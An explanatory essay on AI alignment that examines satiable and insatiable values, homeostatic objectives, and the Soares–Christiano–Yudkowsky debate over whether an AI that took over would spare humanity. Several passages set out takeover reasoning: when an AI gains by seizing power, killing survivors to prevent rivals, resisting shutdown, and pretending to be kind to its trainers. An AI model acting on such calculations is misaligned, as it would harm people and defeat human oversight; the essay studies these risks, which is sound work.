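Whether this outcome counts as benign depends on the test. B survives, but with a tenth of what people wanted it to have. The loss compared with the best achievable outcome is trivial when resources are plentiful. If people have 50 units of A and 5 of B today, the AI with a billion units makes them vastly better off by their own values, while taking away nine tenths of their B. Someone who cares mainly about B could reasonably call that a disaster. If B were the frogs' habitat, the remaining half unit might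 be too small to keep a breeding population alive, and a smooth logarithm doesn't capture that threshold.

If the AI omitted B, the loss would have no limit, because the logarithm falls without limit as *b* approaches zero. Reweighting and omission no longer differ if people instead value *a* + 5 ln(1 + *b*). The ideal allocation then gives B 4 units, but an AI that uses a weight of 0.5 instead of 5 gives it none, because B adds at most 0.5 per unit while A adds 1. Reweighting B therefore loses as much as omitting it, about 4 units of value.

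A much larger danger is that the AI treats the wrong concerns as insatiable. Suppose people value ln *a* + ln *b*, where *a* and *b* are the units given to A and B, so they want an even split of the billion units. If the AI instead maximizes *a* + 5 ln *b*, B gets 5 units rather than 500 million. People would be equally satisfied with an even split of about 141,000 units, so the AI's choice is as bad as wasting 99.99 per cent of the budget.

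### Errors among the insatiable concerns

When the budget grows from 100 units to a billion, maximizing *a* + 5 ln *b* means putting every additional unit into A. An error in a satiable concern's weight therefore matters less as resources grow, but the loss from an error that affects the choice between insatiable concerns grows in proportion to the budget.

Suppose people also have a second linear concern, C, and value a unit of it at 1.2, compared with 1 for a unit of A. They would put nearly everything into C, for a value of about 1.2 billion. An AI that values a unit of C at 0.9 would put nearly everything into A instead, which is worth about a billion to people. They lose about 200 million units of value when the AI undervalues C by a quarter, compared with 7 units when it undervalues B by 90 per cent.

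People's behaviour may also reveal least about these weights, since nobody has had to decide whether to fill a galaxy with happiness or with knowledge. Most of what people buy, vote for and argue about concerns food, housing, health, safety and other things a person can have nearly enough of.

Some concerns can be fully satisfied for each person but not overall, because the number of people can grow. A finite amount of resources could give everyone alive today a comfortable life, but the goal of comfortable lives for as many beings as possible has no such limit. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds might, in several different ways, gain far more than humans from each unit of resources, which would make the problem harder. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster. Its claims could compete with human ones even for people who aren't utilitarians, for instance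 if it had a stronger moral claim to state aid or scarce natural resources.

A concern for total happiness could be fully satisfied if each additional life mattered less than the one before. Beckstead (2013) argues that such views face extreme difficulties. He acknowledges that his alternative also has an awkward consequence, because the simplest plausible assumptions behind his case for shaping the far future imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, outweighs a finite good.

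### Is there a ceiling on how good the future can be?

The central question in the technical part of *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, is whether human values contain any insatiable concern. They compare futures using gambles. A future has half the value of the best feasible one if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between that best future and extinction.

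Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in or near the solar system, wonderfully happy and free, with war ended and nature restored. If value is linear in resources, this utopia is worth almost nothing compared with what is achievable, since even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have only one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. A 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be worth more than a guarantee of the utopia. Most people would find that absurd, which is a reason to think value has a ceiling.

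Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a ceiling usually doesn't help. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, as a logarithm is between a billion and a billion and one. An AI with these values would therefore act as though they were linear, and diminishing returns would not protect its minor concerns.

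The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. If it is low enough for the common-sense utopia to reach at least half of it, a civilization spread across the universe could easily approach it. The result then depends on how the value of good things combines with the harm of bad ones, such as lives of suffering.

Suppose that good things on the scale of *n* star systems are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), so that one system provides half the upper limit of 1, and that bad things subtract value by the same formula. If the two are calculated separately, a civilization with 10^22 star systems gets almost 1 from the good things, but a single system's worth of suffering subtracts 0.5. Suffering in one part in 10^22 of the civilization is therefore enough to lose half the achievable value. The same fraction of the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion is about four millionths of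 a cent.

The AI's weights don't have to be nearly right to meet this extreme demand on the outcome. Suppose an AI has the same two curves but gives bad things only a millionth of their proper weight. Removing the last system's worth of suffering would raise its score by half a millionth. Giving up half of all the good star systems would lower its score by only about 10^−22, so the AI would do that if it had to. The reweighting is harmless here because the score from good things has levelled off. An AI whose score rose linearly with good things would tolerate the suffering whenever removing it meant giving up too many of them.

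The alternative is to subtract the bad things from the good ones before applying the formula. Even a large share of suffering then leaves the total close to the ceiling, so great futures are easy to reach. But Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, on this view, a future with a million galaxies of good lives and a million galaxies of bad ones would be as worthless as extinction, while adding one common-sense utopia would make it mostly great. They also object to putting a ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes, because such a view can favour one option over another that offers at least as good prospects for the universe as a whole. They note that raising the ceiling to avoid these problems would make value nearly linear again, and the view would no longer fit the intuition that a common-sense utopia is close to ideal.

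They don't claim to know which view is right. In one of their examples, the utopia scores 0.0001 on a view without a ceiling and 0.8 on each of two views with a ceiling, for an average of about 0.53. Whether it counts as mostly great therefore depends almost entirely on how likely it is that value levels off. The averaging method also affects the result, and they think the fairest methods would give the view without a ceiling more influence than this average does.

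### How a single flaw can forfeit most of the value

The other argument in *No Easy Eutopia* doesn't depend on ceilings. Moorhouse and MacAskill list ways in which a rich and contented society could still waste most of its potential. It might omit something important, for example by banning the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural. It might get proportions wrong, trading off happiness against suffering incorrectly, or diversity against many copies of the same excellent life. It might also wrongly discount the future. At 2 per cent a year, happiness a thousand years from now counts for less than two billionths as much as happiness today, so later generations can be left with very little even though their weight never reaches zero.

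If the future's value is a product of factors, one low factor is enough to lose most of it, and several low factors are worse still. One model assumes that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, their expected average is 0.5, but their expected product is only about 0.03.

The model assumes that the factors are independent, which probably makes the future look worse than it is. A society wise enough to get population ethics right would be more likely to treat digital minds well too. In the extreme case where all five factors are always equal, the expected product rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and the chance that it exceeds one half rises from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 13 per cent. These figures are still low, but the increase shows that much of the model's pessimism comes from assuming independence.

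Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a stronger pessimistic claim, that the future will be either close to the best possible or nearly worthless. One argument for that claim is that moral value has a ceiling, but according to the paper it is not a strong one. Different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves, which would make intermediate outcomes more likely.

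A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that if people solve the technical problem of controlling AI and give that control to someone well-intentioned, they can work out what is best afterwards, so the answers to the paper's questions need not change what anyone does now. An author replied that the questions do matter, but granted that the work is exploratory. The objection is stronger for satiable concerns than for insatiable ones. A society can feed everyone while it postpones the question, but if it lets an AI commit most resources to one insatiable concern, later reflection may come too late.

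### Satisfied concerns can still absorb resources

An AI may keep using resources after it has satisfied a concern. Suppose it cares only that one species of frog survives. After it has built the ponds, a disease could still kill the frogs, and its sensors could be wrong about how many are alive. It can always build another pond, hire another guard or count the frogs again. Once the frogs' survival is secured, the concern can't be satisfied any further, but each of these steps makes survival slightly more probable, and that probability can keep rising towards 1. Because the AI cares about nothing else, it would use everything it could get, including things that people need.

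A competing concern limits how much an AI will give up to make human survival more certain. Suppose that survival is worth a million units of a linear concern A to the AI, that extinction is certain without safeguards, and that each unit of A given up for safeguards halves the chance of extinction. The nineteenth unit given up buys safety worth about 1.9 units of A, and the twentieth about 0.95, so the AI stops after nineteen. If it valued survival a thousand times less, it would stop after nine, and the chance of extinction would be 1 in 512 instead of about 1 in 524,000.

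If safeguards reduce the risk more slowly as resources are added, approaching certainty takes far more resources. Suppose *s* units reduce the chance of extinction to 1/(1 + *s*). The AI that values survival at a million would use about 1,000 units, leaving a chance of about 1 in 1,000. The AI that values it at a thousand would use about 31, leaving a chance of about 1 in 32. Both AIs put everything else into A, so a competing concern can limit the pursuit of certainty without leaving any resources idle.

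Satiable goals may nonetheless give an AI less reason to seize power. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on what AI designers could learn from the brain, argues that the incentive is much weaker when the AI's objective is bounded and fairly easy to achieve. Suppose an AI gets 99 per cent of what it wants by cooperating, 100 per cent by seizing control, and nothing if it tries to seize control and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. An AI that values every unit equally, and gets 1,000 units by cooperating or a billion by seizing control, should try if its chance is better than one in a million.

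This protection is easy to lose. An AI that could seize control with almost no risk would still do so to gain the last 1 per cent. A small insatiable concern would have a similar effect, because even a tiny weight, multiplied by a billion units, could outweigh all the satiable concerns together.

### Objectives with set points

Some researchers propose building satiation into the AI's objective, modeled on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a set point. In *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022), Beren Millidge observes that hungry people want food less as they eat, and find eating unpleasant once they are full. An animal with a fixed reward for eating would eat itself to death if it had enough food. Millidge suggests giving an AI rewards that shrink, and eventually turn negative, as it gets more of what it is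 pursuing, so that it moves on to its other goals.

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin develop a theory of animal learning in which a reward is an outcome that fulfils a bodily need. In models of this kind, a number called the drive is lowest at the set point and rises with distance from it, and anything that lowers the drive is rewarding. For example, suppose two concerns, A and B, each have a set point of 10, and the drive is the sum of their squared distances from it. If A is at 4 and B is at 8, raising A by 1 lowers the drive by 11, while raising B by 1 lowers it by 3. An AI with this drive therefore attends first to whichever concern is further below its set point.

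If concerns have set points, their weights don't matter once there are enough resources to reach all of them. Suppose each unit of resources raises either concern A or concern B by 1, and an AI multiplies A's squared distance from its set point by ten. With enough resources, the AI still brings both concerns to their set points.

| Resources | A and B with equal weights | A and B with weights of 10 to 1 |
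|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 9.1 and 0.9 |
| 15 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 9.5 and 5.5 |
| 20 or more | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

Below 20 units, the AI neglects B. At 20 units or more, it can bring both concerns to their set points and gains nothing by taking A further, so the tenfold error has no effect.

Having more resources does not correct errors in the set points. If people want 50 units of B, an AI with a set point of 10 will stop at 10 even when it has a billion units to spare. Millidge acknowledges that designers would have to tune the thresholds and slopes so that the penalties start before the AI does anything extreme. He cites obesity as a case where evolution's tuning failed, because it suited a world where food was scarcer and less tempting.

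A designer also has to make the AI follow rewards that change. Millidge considers this easy for a system that plans with an explicit model of the world, since it can plan with the new rewards. It is harder for a system that has learned fixed habits. The reward could in principle stay fixed if it depended on the AI's internal state or whole history, though optimizing over whole histories takes far too much computation. Millidge argues that the safety comes from the negative feedback, not the changing reward.

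Changing preferences also let others exploit the AI. A trader could buy food cheaply from an AI that has just had enough, then sell it back for more when the AI needs it again. Millidge thinks this is tolerable, because the AI loses money only as fast as its needs return.

A set point suits blood sugar, which can be too high, but an AI that penalized any departure from a set point for human happiness would have a reason to make very happy people less happy. A hard plateau would avoid this because it doesn't penalize having more. Neither suits an insatiable concern. If people value every additional happy life, an AI that stops at a fixed number forgoes nearly all the happy lives there could have been.

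Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, include bounded objectives and diminishing returns among the themes of their eight main benchmarks for AI agents. A designer could combine the two, using set points for bodily needs and slowly levelling curves for open-ended goals. The designer would still have to decide which concerns belong in each group, and with a large budget, misclassifying a concern can do far more harm than getting a satiable concern's weight wrong by a factor of ten.

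## Would a tiny weight on human survival keep people alive?

Human survival is a satiable concern. An AI that took over the world might put nearly all its resources into some insatiable goal and still give human survival a tiny weight. Alignment researchers disagree about whether that weight would keep anyone alive.

Much of the dispute took place in comments on posts by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares 2023) considers an AI that doesn't care about people either way. Such an AI would burn the biosphere for energy, because doing so would yield more energy than it takes to reach. It would also enclose the Sun to collect its energy, or take the Sun apart, and either would freeze Earth. The Sun offers vastly more energy than the biosphere, but the AI would still burn the biosphere because it can have both. Human survival is an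 omitted concern in this AI's values, and the AI drives it to its minimum because doing so frees resources.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that he doubted an AI would be totally indifferent to people. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. With so little to gain, even a slight preference about what happens to people would decide whether it kills them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on many minor aims, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

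### How low the weight can be

Suppose the value of the AI's main goal rises linearly with the resources used for it, and using all resources for it has a value of 1. Let *w* be the value the AI places on human survival on the same scale. If keeping people alive takes a share *s* of all resources, the AI loses *s* and gains *w* by doing so, so it keeps them alive if *w* is greater than *s*.

A simple estimate of *s* is the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres. At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth therefore gets *r*²/(4*d*²) of the light, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares leaving this light for Earth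 to Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune.

An AI could keep people alive on much less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so, as Yudkowsky points out, 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. But leaving Earth alone could also mean giving up much more than its sunlight. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on the Sun as raw material, cites a physical limit on computing speed that is proportional to a computer's energy, most of which is in its mass. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so an AI trying to turn all matter into computers would give up thousands of times more by sparing the planet than by sparing its sunlight.

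The table gives each use of resources as a share of the total, first if the AI can reach only the solar system and then if it can reach a galaxy of 100 billion stars like the Sun.

| What the AI gives up | Solar system only | Whole galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Power for 8 billion human bodies | 2 × 10^−15 | 2 × 10^−26 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10^−10 | 4.5 × 10^−21 |
| Earth's matter | 3 × 10^−6 | 3 × 10^−17 |

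If only the solar system is at stake, a weight of one in a trillion (10^−12) is about 450 times too low to save Earth's sunlight. It would still cover the power human bodies use, even if growing food took a hundred times as much. An AI with this weight on human survival might keep everyone alive somewhere, but not on a living Earth. If a galaxy is at stake, the same weight is more than enough to cover Earth's sunlight as well.

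This assumes that the weight is a fixed proportion of everything the AI could have. The AI might instead value human survival as much as some fixed amount of resources, say a ten-billionth of the Sun's output. It would then take Earth's sunlight however many other stars it had, because an AI with linear values gains as much from that light when it is rich as when it is poor. Greater wealth helps people only if the value the AI places on them grows with its wealth, or if its main goal has diminishing returns, as it did for the planner who protected animals once meat was plentiful. Yudkowsky similarly argues that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, rather than on the size of his fortune.

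### Delay, rivals and survivors

An AI that keeps people alive may lose more by delaying its expansion than by leaving Earth its sunlight. Christiano expects that an AI developing industry as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat as a by-product. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by something more like a month than a year. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies keep moving out of reach, so a later start means reaching fewer of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 billion galaxies are within reach and one slips away each year. A month's delay then loses about four parts in a trillion of them. An AI that gives survival a weight of one in a trillion would reject that delay, though it would accept a week's. Earth's sunlight is only about 2 parts in 10^31 of the output of all those galaxies.

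An AI that cares how soon it gets results would lose far more from delay. If it discounted the future at just 1 per cent a year, a month's delay would reduce the value it could achieve by about 0.08 per cent. That is hundreds of millions of times the loss that a weight of one in a trillion on human survival could justify.

Survivors could also be dangerous to the AI. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them looks easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. If survivors had a one-in-a-billion chance of creating a rival that took half of everything, the AI would lose an average of five parts in ten billion by sparing them. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could make the chance of serious trouble much smaller than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another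 commenter thought that several superintelligent guards for each person would not take much more than the person's own food and energy.

The weight *w* has to exceed the sum of the resources people use, the loss from delay and the expected damage survivors might do. For an AI with no rivals, that sum might still be tiny. But Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict among powerful AIs. Moving a few days sooner could win one AI a much larger share, although it gains AIs as a whole almost nothing. If a day's delay lowered an AI's chance of winning everything by one percentage point, the loss would be ten billion times larger than a weight of one in a trillion could justify. Weaker AIs might also kill many people while taking over, for instance by carrying out threats. For reasons like these, Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills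 billions at about 50 per cent, even though he doubts that AIs would be indifferent.

In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI kills more than 99 per cent of people after taking over, and a one-in-three chance that it kills everyone. He later lowered the first figure to about 20 per cent and put the chance that more than half of all people die at 40 per cent. He called his original estimates extremely rough, and in them he didn't count people as killed if an AI preserved their brains and revived them later. He also thinks it would be insane to rely on an AI's mercy.

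Greenblatt's estimates rest partly on the possibility that someone else would pay the AI to spare people, who probably couldn't pay it themselves. By the law of comparative advantage, a country can gain from trading even with one that is worse at producing everything, but Yudkowsky objects that the law assumes both sides go on existing. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the car arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

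Aliens might reward an AI for sparing people, however, and so might people in other possible worlds where humans stayed in control. Christiano suggests that such people could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken control, then reward those that treat humans kindly. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation would have a reason to be kind. If the reward were large enough, the AI would spare people even if it didn't value them at all. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he thinks most people who ask why an AI would kill them have something simpler in mind.

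### Would an AI care about people at all?

Soares thinks the weight would probably be zero, or would be on something other than human survival. He thinks that making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that survives its own reflection, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He doesn't claim that a low weight would be useless, and says people would be safe if an AI enjoyed having them around more than anything it could build from their atoms.

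Yudkowsky calculates that even if Arnault spent his money on random things costing $77 each, he would run out before he had bought three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion possible things. An AI with a random collection of minor interests would therefore probably not care about human survival. But Christiano doesn't think people would be a random choice, because they would have created the AI, interacted with it, and once been important actors in its world. He sees many plausible ways for a mind to end up caring a little about such a civilization.

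The two sides draw different conclusions from the idea that an AI's values would be messy. In a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quoted in Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. Christiano argues that the more varied an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that one of them favours existing people. Both could be right about the same AI, which would use nearly everything for its open-ended preference but leave people enough to survive because it slightly favours them.

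Messy values might also contain a slight preference against people. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another of Soares's 2023 posts, asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty or love of power. The commenter thought death might be preferable to whatever such an AI decided to do with humanity. Christiano accepted that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with what those people want, and said he was arguing only against complete indifference. If sparing people takes only a trillionth of the AI's resources, a faint dislike of them could be as decisive as a faint liking.

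There is little evidence about which preferences training would produce. Christiano points out that humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and that they spend more than a millionth of their resources on the interests of weaker creatures. He summarises Yudkowsky's view as being that human kindness depends on many accidents, such as the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to model other people, and the influence of religion, so machine learning has almost no chance of reproducing it. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, since other minds would have their own causes. He adds that AI developers train systems to imitate people and to appear kind.

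Appearing kind is easier to train than being kind. Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* considers the hope that an AI trained to appear kind would also become kind. People are good at detecting those who only pretend to care, so actually caring is useful in human society, and perhaps an AI could acquire it in a similar way. But an AI much cleverer than its judges could pretend more successfully. Christiano finds one version of this worry persuasive, that training continues after an AI becomes clever, whereas evolution had little time to work on humans once they were clever. But he thinks continued training would remove kindness only if kindness made the AI do worse.

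Carlsmith argues that researchers who count AIs' strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier. In the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection by saying that today's AIs only occasionally face situations radically unlike their training, whereas a superintelligence would face them constantly. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that the book puts little emphasis on the fragility of value because current methods are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not about music. On this view, the AI would not even have the right concerns with the wrong weights.

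### Caring about the right people in the right way

An AI might care slightly about something resembling people without caring about the people who exist. Soares considers this moderately likely, but he doesn't count replacing humanity with an improved copy as survival. He compares such an AI to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

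In that case, the AI must also value existing people as particular individuals, or value what they want, for a tiny weight to keep them alive. Suppose it sets aside a trillionth of its resources for human-like minds, and scores an existing person at 1 and a new design that uses the same power at 1.1. If its values are linear, it spends the whole trillionth on the new design and nothing on keeping existing people alive. Giving human-like minds a thousand times more weight would only produce a thousand times as many replacements.

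Christiano has the second kind of care in mind, a slight wish to help whatever weak agents exist get what they want. He argues that if normal people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated the proposed help, they would try something else. They wouldn't need a perfect theory of the creatures' interests to avoid murdering them. Soares doubts that even humans care in this way. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into beings who understood friendship. He also thinks it would be easy to ruin people by granting their wishes before they were wise enough to choose well. Another participant replied that anyone afraid of doing such harm could leave the creatures alone.

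The argument led Soares to think it slightly more likely that an AI with random values would keep existing people alive and distort them in some way it preferred, instead of killing them.

Other participants disagreed about whether kindness would last once an AI examined its own values. One expected that an AI that thought carefully would stop favouring existing minds over possible ones, and would choose some idealized human-like being that few people would recognize as human. Another replied that an AI with any kindness at the outset would steer its own reflection towards something recognizably kind. Christiano doesn't believe that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures if they reflected for long enough. Even if they did, the remaining 1 per cent of a millionth would be one part in a hundred million, which is still more than he estimates sparing people would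 take.

Carlsmith treats care for what others want as an exception to the fragility of value. If a value system gives some intrinsic weight to how things go by other people's standards, optimizing for it need not turn out badly by those standards. But he worries that an AI optimizing hard for this sort of niceness might have to get the concept exactly right. Leaving people alone is probably safer than optimizing for their wishes, since it doesn't involve searching for an extreme way to be nice.

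### How people treat other species

The 2024 post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* summarizes Christiano's case as an analogy with people, who are somewhat nice to animals. People's record with animals is mixed. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon by 1914, but conservationists rescued the American bison when fewer than a thousand were left.

Soares uses farm animals to argue the opposite. Horse numbers fell sharply after people began to drive cars, and the remaining horses are kept mostly because people like them. Cows are still common because nobody can yet turn their raw materials into anything more useful, and he thinks their numbers could collapse once laboratories can grow meat. Both animals fit the cost condition. People liked horses enough to keep some of them, but not enough to feed as many as before.

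The passenger pigeon's extinction is weaker evidence against Christiano than it seems. Protecting a wild species can mean giving up farmland or a season's income, which is far more than one part in a trillion of what people have. Extinctions show that people have often valued a species at less than such a sacrifice, but not that they would destroy one for almost nothing. The hunters were also competing, so one who spared a flock would have left it for the others. Similarly, an AI that held back for humanity's sake might lose to a rival that didn't.

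The bison example is weaker evidence for human safety than it seems. Conservationists usually try to save the species, not each animal, and a few thousand survivors can count as a success. If an AI cared about humanity in that way, it could keep 8,000 people alive and let the other 99.9999 per cent die. This would take a tiny fraction of the resources needed to keep everyone alive, so an AI that gave humanity too little weight to protect 8 billion people might still protect a few thousand.

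Even people who are kind to animals may not care whether the animals continue to exist. One commenter loathed factory farming and said they would give up a large fraction of their resources to end it. Yet they would not mind a future without chickens, and would not trade one happy human for any number of happy chickens. An AI with similar feelings about people might treat living people well while ensuring that no more are born.

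### Staying alive without staying in control

Suppose everything goes as Christiano hopes, and an AI spends a trillionth of its resources on people. If it can reach 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, people get the output of about 2 billion stars. They would be far richer than today but would have lost almost everything they could have had. Soares thinks it matters little whether people end up with an asteroid, an alien zoo or a star of their own, compared with losing the rest. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families get killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

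A tiny weight on human survival could keep people alive but not in charge. Sparing them might take a trillionth of the resources an AI could have, whereas leaving them in control could mean giving up nearly all of those resources. To leave them in control, an AI with a linear goal would need to weight human control almost as heavily as the goal itself.

Carlsmith therefore doesn't want safety to depend on how an AI weights long-term outcomes. For the sake of argument, he accepts that optimizing very hard for values that aren't exactly right would produce a nearly worthless world, at least if those values give no significant weight to something that is exactly right. He proposes building AIs that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as lying or resisting shutdown, even when those actions would lead to an outcome the AIs prefer.

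He expects such AIs to tolerate more error. Recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible, because only the second task pushes the concept to its extreme. Similarly, an AI might have learned "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. It could still refuse every lie that would help it take over, as long as none of those lies were among the odd cases.

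The weight on refusing still has to be high enough to exceed what the AI could gain from a takeover. Carlsmith advises against absolute prohibitions, because an AI that would never accept any risk of breaking a rule might be too cautious to be useful. But a large enough gain can outweigh any finite weight, so people would still have to keep the AI's chance of a successful takeover low. Even then, the AI might find a way to take over that doesn't involve lying, resisting shutdown or anything else it has learned to reject.

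## Would people with differently weighted values do the same damage?

People's values differ too, and much of the disagreement looks like a difference in weights. Two voters may both care about prosperity and wild places, but only one would accept a slower economy to save a forest. If a powerful optimizer with the wrong weights would ruin the future, then a stranger who gained the AI's power would also ruin it by one's own standards. If the stranger's future would be good, then an AI whose values differed in the same way, and by no more than the stranger's do, should also produce a good future.

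The damage done by reweighted values does not depend on who holds them. People who value 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the units spent on A and B, would lose half of what they could have had to an all-powerful AI that values *a* + 2*b*. They would lose just as much to an equally powerful person with the AI's values. The damage would differ only if the person and the AI differed in something besides their weights, such as how much power they have or what they would come to value after long reflection.

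### Are people a danger to each other's values?

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) sets out the pessimistic case. The extremal Goodhart argument doesn't specify how different two scores must be before strongly optimizing them leads to very different outcomes, so it applies to two people as well as to a person and an AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of experience machines, which give people wonderful experiences of things that aren't happening, and others would be happy to repeat the best experiences forever. Yudkowsky used such futures as examples of lost value. If the friends still wanted them after careful reflection, he would have to regard the friends much as he regards a paperclip maximizer.

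Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who explains why a utilitarian and a religious believer can both want to help the poor today but want very different futures. People develop moral theories to fit the same everyday cases, so the theories agree about those cases but may have little in common at the extremes.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning would lead people to trust nobody else with the future, not even the person they will be after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. He also argues that if small differences between people turn out to be harmless, that is a clue that small differences in AIs may be harmless too.

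Many of these disagreements aren't about weights, however. Someone who is content with experience machines may omit contact with reality from their values entirely. Carlsmith also imagines utilitarians who split because their concepts of the best pleasure differ slightly, and each may give the other's favourite experience no weight.

His comparison of classical and negative utilitarians comes closer to a reweighting. They think alike in many ways, but classical utilitarians aim for as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians would be satisfied with nothingness because they care only about preventing suffering. Suppose a less strict negative utilitarian gave happiness a thousandth of the weight of suffering. If she could create happy lives without any suffering, she would fill the universe with them, as a classical utilitarian would. But suppose every 100 units of happiness brought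 1 unit of suffering. The classical utilitarian would score this at 100 − 1 = 99, but she would score it at 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and leave the universe empty. Whether her weights are harmless or disastrous by classical standards therefore depends on whether technology can separate happiness from suffering.

Ordinary people probably differ most in how much weight they give their own welfare. Suppose a dictator weights her own welfare a million times as heavily as that of each of 8 billion other people, and everyone's welfare is logarithmic in resources. She gives each person a share proportional to their weight, so she keeps about 1/8,000 of all resources and divides the rest equally among everyone else. If welfare were linear in resources, she would keep everything.

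Carlsmith points out that if people are safer because their selfish wants level off like this and leave most resources for others, AIs might be safer for the same reason. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that there is little reason to expect this levelling off even in people. Someone might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more blissful copies of themselves. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that return. People who seem generous today might therefore turn out, with an AI's resources, to have an insatiable concern that nobody had noticed.

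### Values before and after reflection

A powerful agent would have the time and means to work out what it really wanted, so the values it held after long reflection might matter more than the ones it started with. People who begin with different values might all arrive at the same ones. In that case a stranger would be a safe dictator even if value were extremely fragile, while an AI that arrived at slightly different values would not. Or people might never agree, but their remaining differences might do little harm under strong optimization. Whether people converge is therefore separate from whether value is fragile.

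Carlsmith calls convergence among humans a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Soares expects the first AI minds to be messy collections of parts, with goals that depend on exactly how the AIs resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith replies that this describes human minds too. Both humans and AIs can discover that a belief is false when its predictions fail, but they can't test their values this way. For example, people can't find out by experiment that they have given beauty too little weight.

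The agreement that exists today is poor evidence that people would converge. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, whichever way each went, but they could be far apart after 100 miles. Pressure to conform, which someone with total power would not face, also makes people's values look more alike than they otherwise would. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

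People may also refuse to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Forethought gives the example of someone buying their partner a birthday present who suspects that, after countless years of thought, they would no longer see a reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Most people would surely still buy the present.

Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best. People who valued several things would also have to agree on how much weight to give each. Forethought argues that shared human preferences are far too weak to settle so many details. If people do converge, the cause is more likely to be something that would also affect AIs and aliens, such as the strength of the arguments for the correct moral view. Forethought therefore finds the common belief that humans would converge with each other but not with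 AIs less plausible than either broad convergence or almost none.

This argument depends on the target being narrow, but the target can be fairly wide when people differ only in how they weight the same values. Under the ratio-based guarantee, if two people's relative weights differ by at most a factor of two, each would rate the other's ideal future at least half as good as the best feasible one. Shared biology and upbringing might well bring people's weights that close without making them equal. They would do less to align people's concepts, and the guarantee doesn't cover differences in concepts.

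### Does it help if many agents share power?

Human societies have never relied on everyone having the same values. As Carlsmith observes, checks and balances and other limits on power mean that people seldom have to find out what their neighbours would do as dictators. He suggests treating alignment partly as a balance-of-power problem. But he warns that having many powerful AIs is not enough by itself, because people would gain little from a world divided among AIs that maximize staples, thumbtacks and paperclips.

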